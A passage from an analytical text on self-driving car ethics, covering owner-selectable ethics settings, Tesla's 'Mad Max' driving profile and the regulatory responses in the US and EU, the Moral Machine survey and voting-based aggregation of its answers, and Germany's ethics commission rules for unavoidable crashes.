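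The proposal is attractive mainly because it leaves a moral decision to a person instead of a company. People disagree about how much they owe to strangers, and the law sometimes excuses a driver who saves her own life at someone else's expense. But it does so partly because she acts in an emergency, with no time to think. An owner who sets the knob to egoist in advance has time to think, so that reason for excusing her doesn't apply. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks an algorithm is to blame for the harm it does.

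The knob also can't reflect the pedestrian's values. She may be an altruist, but her chance of surviving depends on the setting a stranger chose. Some countries restrict what a car may do in such a crash, which would limit the settings owners could choose.

### Two owners and a common setting

In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all choose that way. They conclude that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in people's own interest, even though it might sacrifice them.

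In the invented example below, Maya and Tom each own a car, and each sometimes walks in front of the other's car. An impartial setting adds 1 to the owner's expected harm, because the car may sacrifice its owner. A protective setting adds 3 to the other person's expected harm.

| | Tom's car is impartial | Tom's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's car is impartial | Maya 1, Tom 1 | Maya 4, Tom 0 |
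| Maya's car is protective | Maya 0, Tom 4 | Maya 3, Tom 3 |

If Tom's car is impartial, Maya reduces her harm from 1 to 0 by choosing protection. If his is protective, she reduces it from 4 to 3. Tom reasons the same way, so both choose protection and suffer 3 each, though each would suffer only 1 if both cars were impartial. Neither can fix this alone, and a promise to choose the impartial setting would be hard to check because Maya can't see how Tom has set his car.

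The conclusion depends on each owner losing more from other people's protective cars (3) than she gains from her own (1). That is plausible on average, since an impartial car sacrifices its passenger only when doing so prevents more harm than it causes, but it need not be true of everyone. Suppose Tom drives almost everywhere, so Maya's protective setting adds only 0.5 to his harm. He then suffers 0.5 when both cars are protective and 1 when both are impartial, so a mandatory impartial setting makes him worse off. One can still defend the rule to him as a duty to pedestrians, but not on the grounds that it benefits him.

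Someone who doesn't own a car has no setting to trade and only bears the risk. A common impartial setting helps her more than it helps Maya, but owners bargaining among themselves would have no reason to consult her.

The dilemma also assumes that owners think only of themselves. If Maya gives harm to Tom more than a third of the weight she gives harm to herself, she chooses the impartial setting without any law, because sparing herself 1 unit of harm isn't worth adding 3 to his. On the scale that Schwarting and colleagues use, a weight of one third is an angle of about 18°, well below the angle for equal concern. Study 4 is evidence that many buyers give others less weight than that when their own lives are at stake, though they might give more when only a few seconds are at stake.

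### Tesla's "Mad Max" profile

Tesla sells something close to an "egoist" knob for ordinary driving, though no carmaker sells one with that label. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. It costs $99 a month in the United States, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Drivers can choose among speed profiles, and one of the faster ones is called Hurry.

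On 16 October 2025 Tesla released a driving profile named Mad Max. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025) reproduces the release note from a user's post. In the note, Tesla promises "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", but doesn't specify how much higher the speeds are or whether they stay within the speed limit. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that Tesla promoted the profile on social media as ideal for drivers running late.

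Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, originally described Mad Max mode as a way to get through dense stop-and-go traffic, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Jalopnik also relays reports of Teslas driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs, and infers that the software chooses to break the law. This is plausible for speeding, since Tesla advertised higher speeds, but a missed stop sign could just as well be an error. The reports come from individual drivers, so they don't show how often either happens.

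Each part of the profile affects other people differently. More frequent lane changes mostly affect other drivers, who have to brake or make room. Higher speeds affect everyone, but pedestrians the most.

### What the federal regulator asked

NHTSA had begun investigating FSD nine days before the new profile came out. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. The reports mostly concern cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA said it might also consider other kinds of violation if it received evidence of them.

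After the release, the agency contacted Tesla for more information about Mad Max. In a statement carried in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the agency placed full responsibility for the driving, and for obeying traffic law, on the person in the driver's seat.

NHTSA sent Tesla its formal questions on 3 December, by which time it had 62 complaints. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks about red lights, wrong-way driving, improper use of lanes and railway crossings, and whether the software warns drivers of what it is about to do. For each incident, the agency requests the software version, the place, the time and the car's speed when it first alerted the driver. But the letter doesn't mention speeding or speed profiles. Unless Tesla volunteers which profile each driver had selected, NHTSA won't be able to tell whether cars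 on Mad Max run more red lights than cars on a gentler setting.

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February to say how many miles its cars had driven with FSD on and off. Nobody can calculate a rate of violations without those figures. In March, Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) still listed the red-light investigation among Tesla's open cases. The wider probe in its headline is a separate one, about cameras in fog and glare.

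By October 2026, NHTSA was also deciding whether to investigate a petition's claim that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency puts the fleet concerned at about 1,000 vehicles, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

### Europe caps the setting

European regulators have dealt with the owner's choice of speed more directly. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, and nine other countries have since recognised the approval. The approved version let the driver choose how far the car could exceed the speed limit, up to 50%.

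In September the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked the EU to reject this feature. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the council argues that a United Nations regulation forbids driver-assistance systems from letting drivers set a default speed above the limit. The council also objected to another feature, which adjusts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings, because it says these can include the speed of other cars. If the other cars are speeding, the Tesla speeds too, which makes speeding look a little more normal to other drivers.

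Germany then made a lower margin a condition of its support for approval across the EU. On 3 November the RDW announced that it had cut the maximum from 50% to 10%, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports. The margin also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car, perhaps to answer the objection about defaults. The software's new name is Tesla Assisted Driving.

UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe* gives the example of a street with a 30 km/h limit, where the old margin allowed 45 km/h. The table shows how the extra speed affects someone on foot, assuming constant braking at 7 m/s². The last column gives the car's remaining speed at the point where a car travelling at the limit would have stopped, if both braked from the same place.

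| Margin | Speed (km/h) | Time per kilometre (seconds) | Braking distance (metres) | Remaining speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 120 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 33 | 109 | 6.0 | 14 |
| 50% | 45 | 80 | 11.2 | 34 |

At the old maximum, the owner saves 40 seconds per kilometre, and a pedestrian whom a law-abiding car would just have missed is hit at 34 km/h. At the new maximum, the owner saves 11 seconds per kilometre, and the same pedestrian is hit at 14 km/h. The cap removes most of the danger, but the owner still saves time by putting pedestrians at more risk.

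It also depends on the car detecting the speed limit correctly. Auto.cz mentions a Belgian test in which the software repeatedly used the wrong speed in 30 km/h zones, with neither of the disputed features switched on. If a car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, a 10% margin over the limit allows it to drive at 55 km/h.

The cap complicates Bonnefon and colleagues' warning that regulation delays adoption. Tesla accepted a limit on what owners may choose and won the support of the EU's largest country in return. The EU hasn't voted yet and, UA.News reports, won't before December. Still, governments can also delay a car they consider too aggressive, so a rule that puts off some buyers may bring the car to others sooner.

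### Human drivers already choose

Human drivers decide how closely to follow, how often to change lanes and how hard to accelerate. The law gives them a good deal of discretion, and many drivers go beyond what it allows. If people may drive briskly themselves, it seems odd to forbid them from having their cars do the same. They may even be safer with the software, which doesn't get angry or look at a phone.

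This argument works only for choices within the law, so it doesn't cover speeding, which a human driver has no right to do either. Tesla's defenders could answer that a car at the limit is a nuisance, or even a danger, when everyone around it is going faster. The RDW describes the margin similarly, as a deviation for safety and the flow of traffic. That may justify a small margin on a motorway, but it is hard to see why traffic flow would require driving at 45 km/h on a 30 km/h street with people on foot.

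A human who speeds down a residential street has to keep deciding to do so and may slow down when she sees a child, whereas a subscriber chooses once from a menu and then relies on software that someone else wrote. If one in 20 of the cars in NHTSA's investigation used the fastest profile, about 144,000 cars would follow the same driving rules, including any flawed ones. Tesla decides which options appear on the menu, and can sell the subscriber faster driving without asking anyone else on the street.

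But Tesla, like Waymo, can correct all its cars with one update, so it has more responsibility than a company that merely sells fast cars.

The American approach puts nearly all the responsibility on the driver. This fits the law, because FSD requires supervision, but it relies on the driver's attention, as Uber did in Tempe. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was on. In experiments Kahl describes, Awad and colleagues studied crashes in which both the human and the machine make a mistake, and concluded that the public may blame the machine too little. If so, a company could sell a more aggressive driving profile and leave its customers to take most of the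 blame.

Letting owners choose seems acceptable for settings that mainly affect the people in the car, such as how gently it accelerates on an empty road. The case for a common rule is stronger for speed near pedestrians than for crashes, where Gogoll and Müller make it, because a speed limit would matter on every trip and barely inconvenience the owner.

The driver's responsibility also ends when the car has no driver. The Associated Press reports that Musk wants to run driverless taxis and to let Tesla owners rent out their own cars as taxis when they aren't using them. If those owners could still select a profile, they would earn more from a faster car without being in it, and passengers as well as pedestrians would be subject to a setting someone else had chosen.

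## The Moral Machine survey and the voting system built on it

A government could ask the public how self-driving cars should treat other people, rather than leave the decision to owners or companies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere polled the public on a very large scale with the Moral Machine, an online game about who should die when a self-driving car can't avoid a crash. Some of them then helped turn the answers into a system that decides such cases by a kind of vote.

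Unavoidable crashes are rare, but the same method could choose between any two ways of driving. Its arithmetic also shows what can happen when designers combine the views of a million people who disagree.

### Thirteen dilemmas

In the game, a car's brakes have failed and it can only stay on course or swerve. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car. The player clicks on the outcome she prefers, and each session has 13 such dilemmas.

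The website varied nine factors: whether the car had to swerve, and whether the victims were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally. Some scenarios added characters such as doctors, criminals and pregnant women. Separating the effects of so many factors takes far more answers than an ordinary survey collects. The Moral Machine was available in ten languages and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million participants.

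Players most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing elderly ones, which means players chose the young about three times in four when the two were opposed. They had a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. They were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

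About 493,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men, for instance, favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

### Differences between countries

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence, including France itself. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people.

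Players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. A car trained on their answers would therefore tend to give less protection to someone crossing where Elaine Herzberg did than a car trained on answers from a poorer country with weaker institutions. If each country used the average of its own players' answers, a car might change whom it spares when it crosses a border.

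Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know these preferences, because people who find the rules unacceptable may refuse to buy self-driving cars or to tolerate them on the road. They don't conclude that cars should follow the preferences.

### From answers to weights

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, go further and use the answers to make the decision. Their system has four steps:

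1. **Collect comparisons.** They took 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.
2. **Model each voter.** They describe every outcome by 23 numbers, including how many of each of 20 types of character die and whether the victims are passengers. For each voter, they estimate how much each number matters to her.
3. **Average the weights** of all the voters, which gives a single model.
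4. **Choose an option.** In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest score.

The researchers complete the first three steps in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run a million models. They intend the fourth step only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law doesn't settle.

In the second step, a voter's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum, much like a planner's cost function:

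*utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃*

The *x*'s describe the outcome and the *w*'s are her weights. The model assumes that people answer somewhat at random:

*probability of choosing X over Z = Φ(utility of X − utility of Z)*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If two outcomes have equal utility, the voter chooses each half the time. She chooses the better one 69% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.5, and more than 99% of the time if they differ by 2.6. The software searches for the weights that make her answers most probable.

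The model infers how strongly a person feels from how consistently she answers. Someone who agonises over the dilemmas and sometimes changes her mind therefore gets smaller weights than someone who calmly applies one simple rule to all of them, though she may care just as much.

Fourteen answers are also too few to determine 23 weights. Usually many sets of weights match all of a voter's answers, and doubling every weight in such a set makes the fit look even better. The size of her weights then depends on something other than her answers, such as when the software stops searching. This is a problem because the third step averages the weights instead of using only the order of each voter's preferences, so people with larger weights have more influence.

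### Two voters against one

In this invented example, the system uses only two features: the number of people killed, and whether they are passengers (1 if so, 0 if not). The car must kill either one passenger or two pedestrians. Utilities are negative because all the outcomes are bad, so the better outcome is the one with the utility closest to zero.

| | Weight per death | Weight if passengers die | One passenger dies | Two pedestrians die |
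|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Jonas | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Clara | −0.4 | −3 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Average | −0.8 | −1.33 | −2.13 | −1.6 |

Ines and Jonas would both have the car kill one passenger rather than two pedestrians, while Clara would have it kill the pedestrians. Ines and Jonas would win a majority vote by two to one, but averaging all three people's weights results in Clara's choice, because she prefers it by 2.6 and they prefer theirs by only 0.5 each, or 1.0 together.

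It isn't obvious that Clara should have extra influence over which strangers die because she holds her opinion firmly. One can defend the result on the grounds that majority vote lets two people with a slight preference overrule one who feels strongly, which seems wrong in many decisions. If two colleagues mildly prefer a restaurant where the third can't eat anything, they should go elsewhere. But the third colleague has an interest at stake, whereas Clara has only an opinion about what should happen to other people.

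Rewarding strong views also rewards exaggeration. Suppose Clara's real weight for passengers is −1 instead of −3. Averaging would then favor killing the passenger (−1.47 against −1.6). Clara can't type in a weight, but she can answer every dilemma as though only the passengers mattered, and the software may give her the −3 that changes the result. Ines and Jonas can do the same in the other direction. If both triple their weights, their combined preference for their option is 3.0, which exceeds Clara's 2.6.

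### Why the voting rules agree

Different voting rules often pick different winners from the same votes. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) gives an example with three voters. Two rank option *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, while the other ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* third. Option *a* wins if the rule picks the option with the most first places, but *b* wins if it picks the one with the fewest last places, because nobody ranks *b* last. The second rule gives more protection to people who find an option terrible, so a designer would normally have to choose between the rules on moral grounds.

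Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system doesn't face this choice. The third step leaves a single model, which gives each option an average utility plus random variation of the same size for every option. If *a* has a higher average utility than *b*, every ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. So *a* gets at least as many first places as *b* and no more last places, and *b* can't beat it head to head. Any rule that treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking, must therefore count the option with the highest average utility among its winners. Most common voting rules meet both conditions, so the car can pick that option without holding a vote.

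The proof is sound, but the voting rules give the same result only because averaging has already removed the disagreement between voters. The model treats every voter as the same average person, with only random differences between them. In the example above, it implies that about 70% of voters would rather kill the two pedestrians, when two of the three would rather kill the passenger.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately. A designer could then keep Clara's view separate from the view Ines and Jonas share. But the proof would no longer apply, and the choice of voting rule would matter again.

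### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report that the averaged model is 98.2% accurate when the car has two options and 95.1% accurate when it has ten. These figures measure agreement with the voters' separate models, not with real votes. In 3,000 test cases, the researchers checked whether the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count of rankings drawn at random from the separate models. A Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it.

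The figures therefore measure how much is lost by averaging the models. They are good evidence that little is lost on this dataset, but not that the models describe the voters correctly, let alone that the decisions are right.

The test would even count the example with Ines, Jonas and Clara as a success. Ines and Jonas each have a 69% chance of choosing to kill the passenger, according to their separate models, and Clara has less than a 1% chance. The average is 46%, so killing the pedestrians also wins the Borda count. A mild preference counts as only slightly more than half a vote for the preferred option, whereas in a show of hands it would count as a whole vote.

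Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test the second step on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. They tested it on simulated voters. With 20 voters and 10 features, the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, they were right 74.6% of the time after 30 answers per voter. The real voters gave about half that many answers each, and the system has 23 features.

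The researchers expect much of this error to cancel out among so many people. That is reasonable for random errors, but mistakes that most voters share, such as misreading the pictures in the same way, won't cancel out however many people vote. More answers per person would help. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many voters answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

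### How often a minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to minorities. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another, and treat each group's weights as an arrow. All the arrows have the same length, so nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. The angle between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90° they disagree about half of all pairs of options, and at 180° about every pair. When they disagree, the minority wins this share of the disputes:

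*share = angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the minority and the majority*

The formula gives these results when everyone answers honestly:

| Pairs on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 39% |
| Half | 16% | 37% |
| Two thirds | 12% | 34% |
| Five sixths | 6% | 26% |

A minority always gets its way less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the gap widens the more it disagrees with everyone else. When two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the shorter one to the longer one mostly reduces the longer one's length and barely changes its direction.

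One defence of averaging is that a united minority would win no disputes at all under majority vote. It is also unclear whether every minority should win in proportion to its size. If a fifth of people want cars to spare executives rather than homeless people, nobody is wronged when that fifth loses every time. But a minority of wheelchair users who object to a rule that endangers them would be wronged if they always lost. The formula can't distinguish between these groups because it includes only their size and how much they disagree with the majority.

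### Strategic answers

Giving everyone's weights the same length also limits exaggeration, but doesn't prevent it. If we rescale the weights of Ines, Jonas and Clara this way, the car narrowly chooses to kill the passenger (−1.27 against −1.28). Clara can reverse the choice by pretending that the number of deaths doesn't matter to her, and Ines and Jonas can then change it back by pretending that only the number of deaths matters to them.

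Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its own real view. So if the two sides reach an equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no equilibrium, and each side always has a reason to change its answers again.

This objection is weak against the data that Noothigattu and colleagues used. The Moral Machine began as research into how people judge such crashes, so its players had little reason to lie, and each was only one of 1.3 million voters. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group could sway the result without coordinating, as long as they knew the current average and the sizes of the groups. Few people playing an online game would work out how to use that knowledge. But if the answers controlled real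 cars, carmakers and campaign groups would have a reason to work it out and tell their supporters how to answer.

Two other aggregation rules are harder to manipulate. One uses the middle weight for each feature instead of the average. In the example, the middle weights are −1 and −0.5, however extreme Clara's answers are. But if voters form two groups and everyone within each group agrees, the larger group wins every dispute, even when everyone answers honestly.

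The system could also pick one voter at random and use her weights. Voters gain nothing by lying, since their answers matter only if they are chosen, and a group with 20% of the voters can expect to win 20% of the disputes. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have called this method "unattractive" because it leaves too much to chance. It also ignores everyone who isn't drawn. If a city drew one voter for the whole fleet, its cars might follow an extremist for years. If it drew a new one for each car, people on the street couldn't know which rules the next car would follow.

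### Volunteers and onlookers

The 1.3 million voters are people who found a website and chose to play. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection, but point out that the results match known cultural differences. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its players' answers tended to differ from those of American players, with a correlation of 0.49. This is decent evidence that the answers reflect something real about each country, but it doesn't show that the players resemble the rest of their country's population.

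An average over volunteers also gives each country influence in proportion to its number of players. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of players ranged from 101 to 448,125. Designers could correct this by counting each country in proportion to its population, or by using only answers from the place where a car drives. They could also adjust for age or gender, though only about a fifth of the participants supplied that information. Since these characteristics never reversed a preference, adjusting for them might matter little for broad questions such as whether to spare more lives. It could matter in close cases, where a small change in the average weights changes who is hit.

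Even a perfectly representative sample would consist mostly of people whom self-driving cars don't put at risk. The Moral Machine collects moral opinions, which differ from the interests of the people who are at risk. Someone who lives far from any self-driving car has as much say as someone who crosses in front of one every morning. People with criminal records have the same interest in staying alive as anyone else, but under the voting system their protection depends on strangers' opinions of them.

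Onlookers do have the advantage of not judging their own case. Surveys of buyers suggest that people favour themselves when they choose a car to ride in, so a vote among passengers might produce a car that favours its passengers much more. Most adults who answer the Moral Machine survey are also pedestrians for part of the day, and small children, who can't answer it, are still favoured in the results because adults want to protect them.

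A city could combine the two approaches by asking a balanced group of people whom the cars affect. The food project did something like this with a few dozen voters drawn from donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these voters as well informed and exceptionally thoughtful. For robotaxis, the equivalent would be a panel of passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and drivers from the city where the cars operate. Somebody would still have to decide how many seats each group gets, which is again a decision about standing and weight.

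### Traits that shouldn't count

The system's features include gender, age, fitness, profession and whether someone is homeless or a criminal. Many people think that whether to run over a homeless person instead of an executive should never be put to a vote, even a fair one. Germany's ethics commission, for example, prohibits distinctions by personal traits in such crashes.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the choice of features may be contentious, and expect it to be a major issue for any ethical system based on machine learning. A designer can at least remove gender and profession and fit the models again. The researchers would also apply legal and ethical principles first, and use the vote only to settle what these leave open. But whoever chooses the features decides which differences between people the public may vote on, and the votes can't settle that choice. Removing age would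 overrule one of the strongest preferences in the survey, while keeping it would signal to older people that their lives count for less.

### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

Every player knew who would die, but Awad and colleagues acknowledge that a real car will more often have to divide a risk of harm among people than choose a victim. The features also leave out the severity of injuries, so the system can't compare a broken leg with a death.

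A designer could multiply each outcome's utility by its probability. With the averaged weights above, a 10% chance of killing the passenger would then count as −0.21 instead of −2.13. This calculation is simple, but the survey gives no evidence that people judge risks this way, and Krügel and Uhl's results on small risks suggest they may not.

It would be better to ask people about the choices cars make every day. The same software could show them two ways of passing a cyclist that differ in features such as the gap, the delay and how far the car crosses the centre line. Averaging would still have the faults described above, but the weights would apply on every trip.

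### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits what any voting rule can achieve. Suppose there are at least three options, and people may rank them in any order. Then no rule for combining their rankings into one group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
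- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with two voters and five options. One voter ranks the options *x, u, v, y, w* and the other ranks them *y, w, x, u, v*. In a Borda count, *x* wins with six points to *y*'s five. If *u* and *v*, which both lost, are removed, *y* beats *x* by three points to two. A car using this rule might switch paths because its sensors had ruled out two other paths it wasn't going to take.

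The theorem does not appear to rule out the averaging system. If everyone gives one option a higher utility than another, its average utility is also higher. The comparison of two options depends only on their own utilities, so removing a third does not change their order. No voter has a special role. Fioravanti and colleagues write that their results for this kind of model "avoid many impossibilities" in voting theory.

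This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, because the system doesn't meet its assumptions. The theorem covers rules that use only voters' rankings, while the averaging system also uses the strength of their preferences. If Clara multiplied all her weights by ten, her ranking of every set of options would stay the same, but the average would change. The system therefore needs a common unit for different people's utilities, and as we have seen, the size of a voter's weights is a poor measure of how much she cares. Without a limit on that size, one voter with enormous weights could decide every outcome.

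The voting rules agree for a similar reason. Arrow's theorem allows any combination of rankings, including those in which majorities go round in a circle, as with the passenger, the pedestrian and the driver behind in the opening example. A single average model can never produce such a circle, so it would still produce a clear winner when the real voters' majorities form one.

### Ruling options out

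Designers could also use people's views to exclude unacceptable behaviour and leave the final choice to someone else. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this as collective consent. Each voter says how much she likes each option and which ones she finds acceptable. Society may consent to all, some or none of the options.

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent. Too few people may accept an option, it may impose too much on a minority, or a clearly better option may be available. A simple threshold, such as acceptance by half the voters, covers only the first reason.

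For the second, they let a minority block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and rank it near the bottom. In the basic version, a group with 20% of the voters can block an option if its members agree that more than 80% of the options are better. With ten options, the group can block only an option that all its members rank last. This protects minorities in proportion to their size, but it can let through an option that hardly anyone accepts.

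Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares the size of the opposing group with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with all voters. If 20% oppose an option and the other 80% accept it, the group's strength is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, and it can block the two options its members rank lowest. As acceptance falls, the opponents gain power, and no option passes unless at least half of the voters accept it. However, the rule can exclude every option, and a car must do something. To deal with the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a comparison between the remaining options. If everyone accepts at least one option, this comparison removes any option that somebody rejects.

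They tested these rules on several datasets, including weights for 137 people from Moral Machine dilemmas. In each of 60 trials, the voters judged 100 randomly generated policies. In every trial, the basic blocking rule let through at least one policy with less than majority support. The simple majority threshold never let through a policy that a minority should have been able to block, but it did in 37 of 60 similar trials on kidney allocation. So for this kind of crash, protecting minorities may make less difference than the theory suggests.

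Every Moral Machine trial also contained at least one policy that all 137 voters accepted. However, the researchers calculated acceptance from the weights instead of asking people what they would accept. They also assumed honest answers and left open how well the rules would withstand strategic ones. A group could gain power by claiming to find more options unacceptable than it really does.

Letting a minority block a proposal suits ordinary driving better than averaging does. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, for example, have rolled forward while a pedestrian was still in the crosswalk. If a proposal to allow this were decided by averaging, many passengers who each save a few seconds could outweigh a small number of blind pedestrians who find it frightening. Under collective consent, the blind pedestrians could block the proposal if they were a large enough share of the voters and ranked it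 low enough. In a whole city they would probably be too few, so their protection would depend on who was invited to vote.

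## Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes and a planner that divides risk

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed 14 experts to write ethical rules for self-driving cars, including rules for crashes that a car can't avoid. They published 20 rules the following June in the BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, led the commission. Its members included academics in law, philosophy and technology assessment, an auxiliary bishop, a former federal prosecutor and the head of the national consumer federation. A Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of the motoring club ADAC also had seats. No member represented an organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people.

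Four of the commission's requirements matter most in an unavoidable crash:

- Protecting human life comes first, so the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- The car must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
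- People involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who aren't.

Germany's ban on considering personal traits applies only when a crash is unavoidable, so a car may still slow down more for children than for adults.

The commission also held that no programmed choice between one life and another can be ethically beyond question. An interview with one of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, is headed "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". But if a car has no instructions for such a case and brakes in its lane, it hits whoever is there, and the programmer has decided that by default.

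For everyday traffic, the commission asked for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This request would affect far more trips than the rules for unavoidable crashes, but the commission did not specify any speeds or distances.

### Where the rules pull against each other

The ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce the number of injuries. The commission argues that they are compatible because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. A program that lowers everyone's risk equally is therefore in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody could identify beforehand.

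An invented example shows why the word "equally" matters. Suppose 100 unavoidable crashes a year each threaten a pair of people on one side and a lone person on the other. Cars that pick a side at random kill 100 people in pairs and 50 on their own. Cars that always hit the smaller number kill 100 people, all on their own, so deaths fall by a third. If everyone is equally likely to be in a pair, everyone's risk also falls by a third. But the risk doubles for a woman who always walks alone, so the program isn't justified under the commission's test.

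The commission could not agree about cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. It thought saving as many as possible might be reasonable there, but recommended further study.

The commission's rules also conflict in its example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. The car can hit the children or drive over the cliff and kill its driver. The commission held that nobody may oblige a driver to sacrifice himself, but also that people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't. If the children count as uninvolved, the car has no permissible option, but if playing in the road makes them involved, the rule meant to protect bystanders doesn't protect them. The commission didn't define involvement, and a robotaxi passenger who has never driven is just as hard to classify.

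Even the rule of putting people before property is difficult to apply in some cases. The commission mentions a damaged tanker that spills oil and a crash that cuts off a city's electricity, either of which could injure people later. It kept the rule because a car can follow it with existing technology and it gives a good result most of the time. This is a sensible reason, though a car that follows the rule will sometimes cause the greater harm.

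The commission also defended drivers' freedom. It wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, and that people should remain free to make unreasonable choices, such as driving more aggressively. This is a weak defence of aggressive driving near pedestrians, who bear much of the risk, though it is a fair objection to a state that protects drivers from themselves.

### What the 2021 law kept

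According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules in August 2017. A law on driverless cars followed in 2021. The government's bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

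1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each is and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it must endanger one human life or another, it doesn't weigh them by personal characteristics.

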